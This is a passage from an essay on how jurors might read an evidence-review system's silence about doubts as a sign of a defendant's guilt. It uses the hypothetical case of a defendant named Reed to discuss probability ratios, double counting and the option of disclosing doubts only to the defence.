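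Improving the system makes this worse. If it raised doubts about 90% of innocent defendants and 10% of guilty ones, silence would have a ratio of 9 and raise Reed's probability of guilt to 97%. No design can avoid this, because if the system raises doubts more often about innocent defendants, it must be silent more often about guilty ones.

Much of that increase would be double counting for a juror who has already weighed the evidence, because the system found no doubts in the same file. She might not notice this. Reporting weak doubts could have the same effect as reporting none. If people can take weak evidence of guilt as a sign of innocence, they may also take a trivial doubt about the shoe survey as a sign that the system found no stronger one.

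Courts could reduce the problem by giving the doubts only to the defence, before the trial, and forbidding anyone to mention that the system had been used. Reed's lawyer would then choose which doubts to raise, and the jury would not know how many the system had found. Hiding the system's use becomes harder once people know that every defence lawyer has one. A judge sitting without a jury would certainly know this, and might wonder why Reed's lawyer said so little about the shoe mark.
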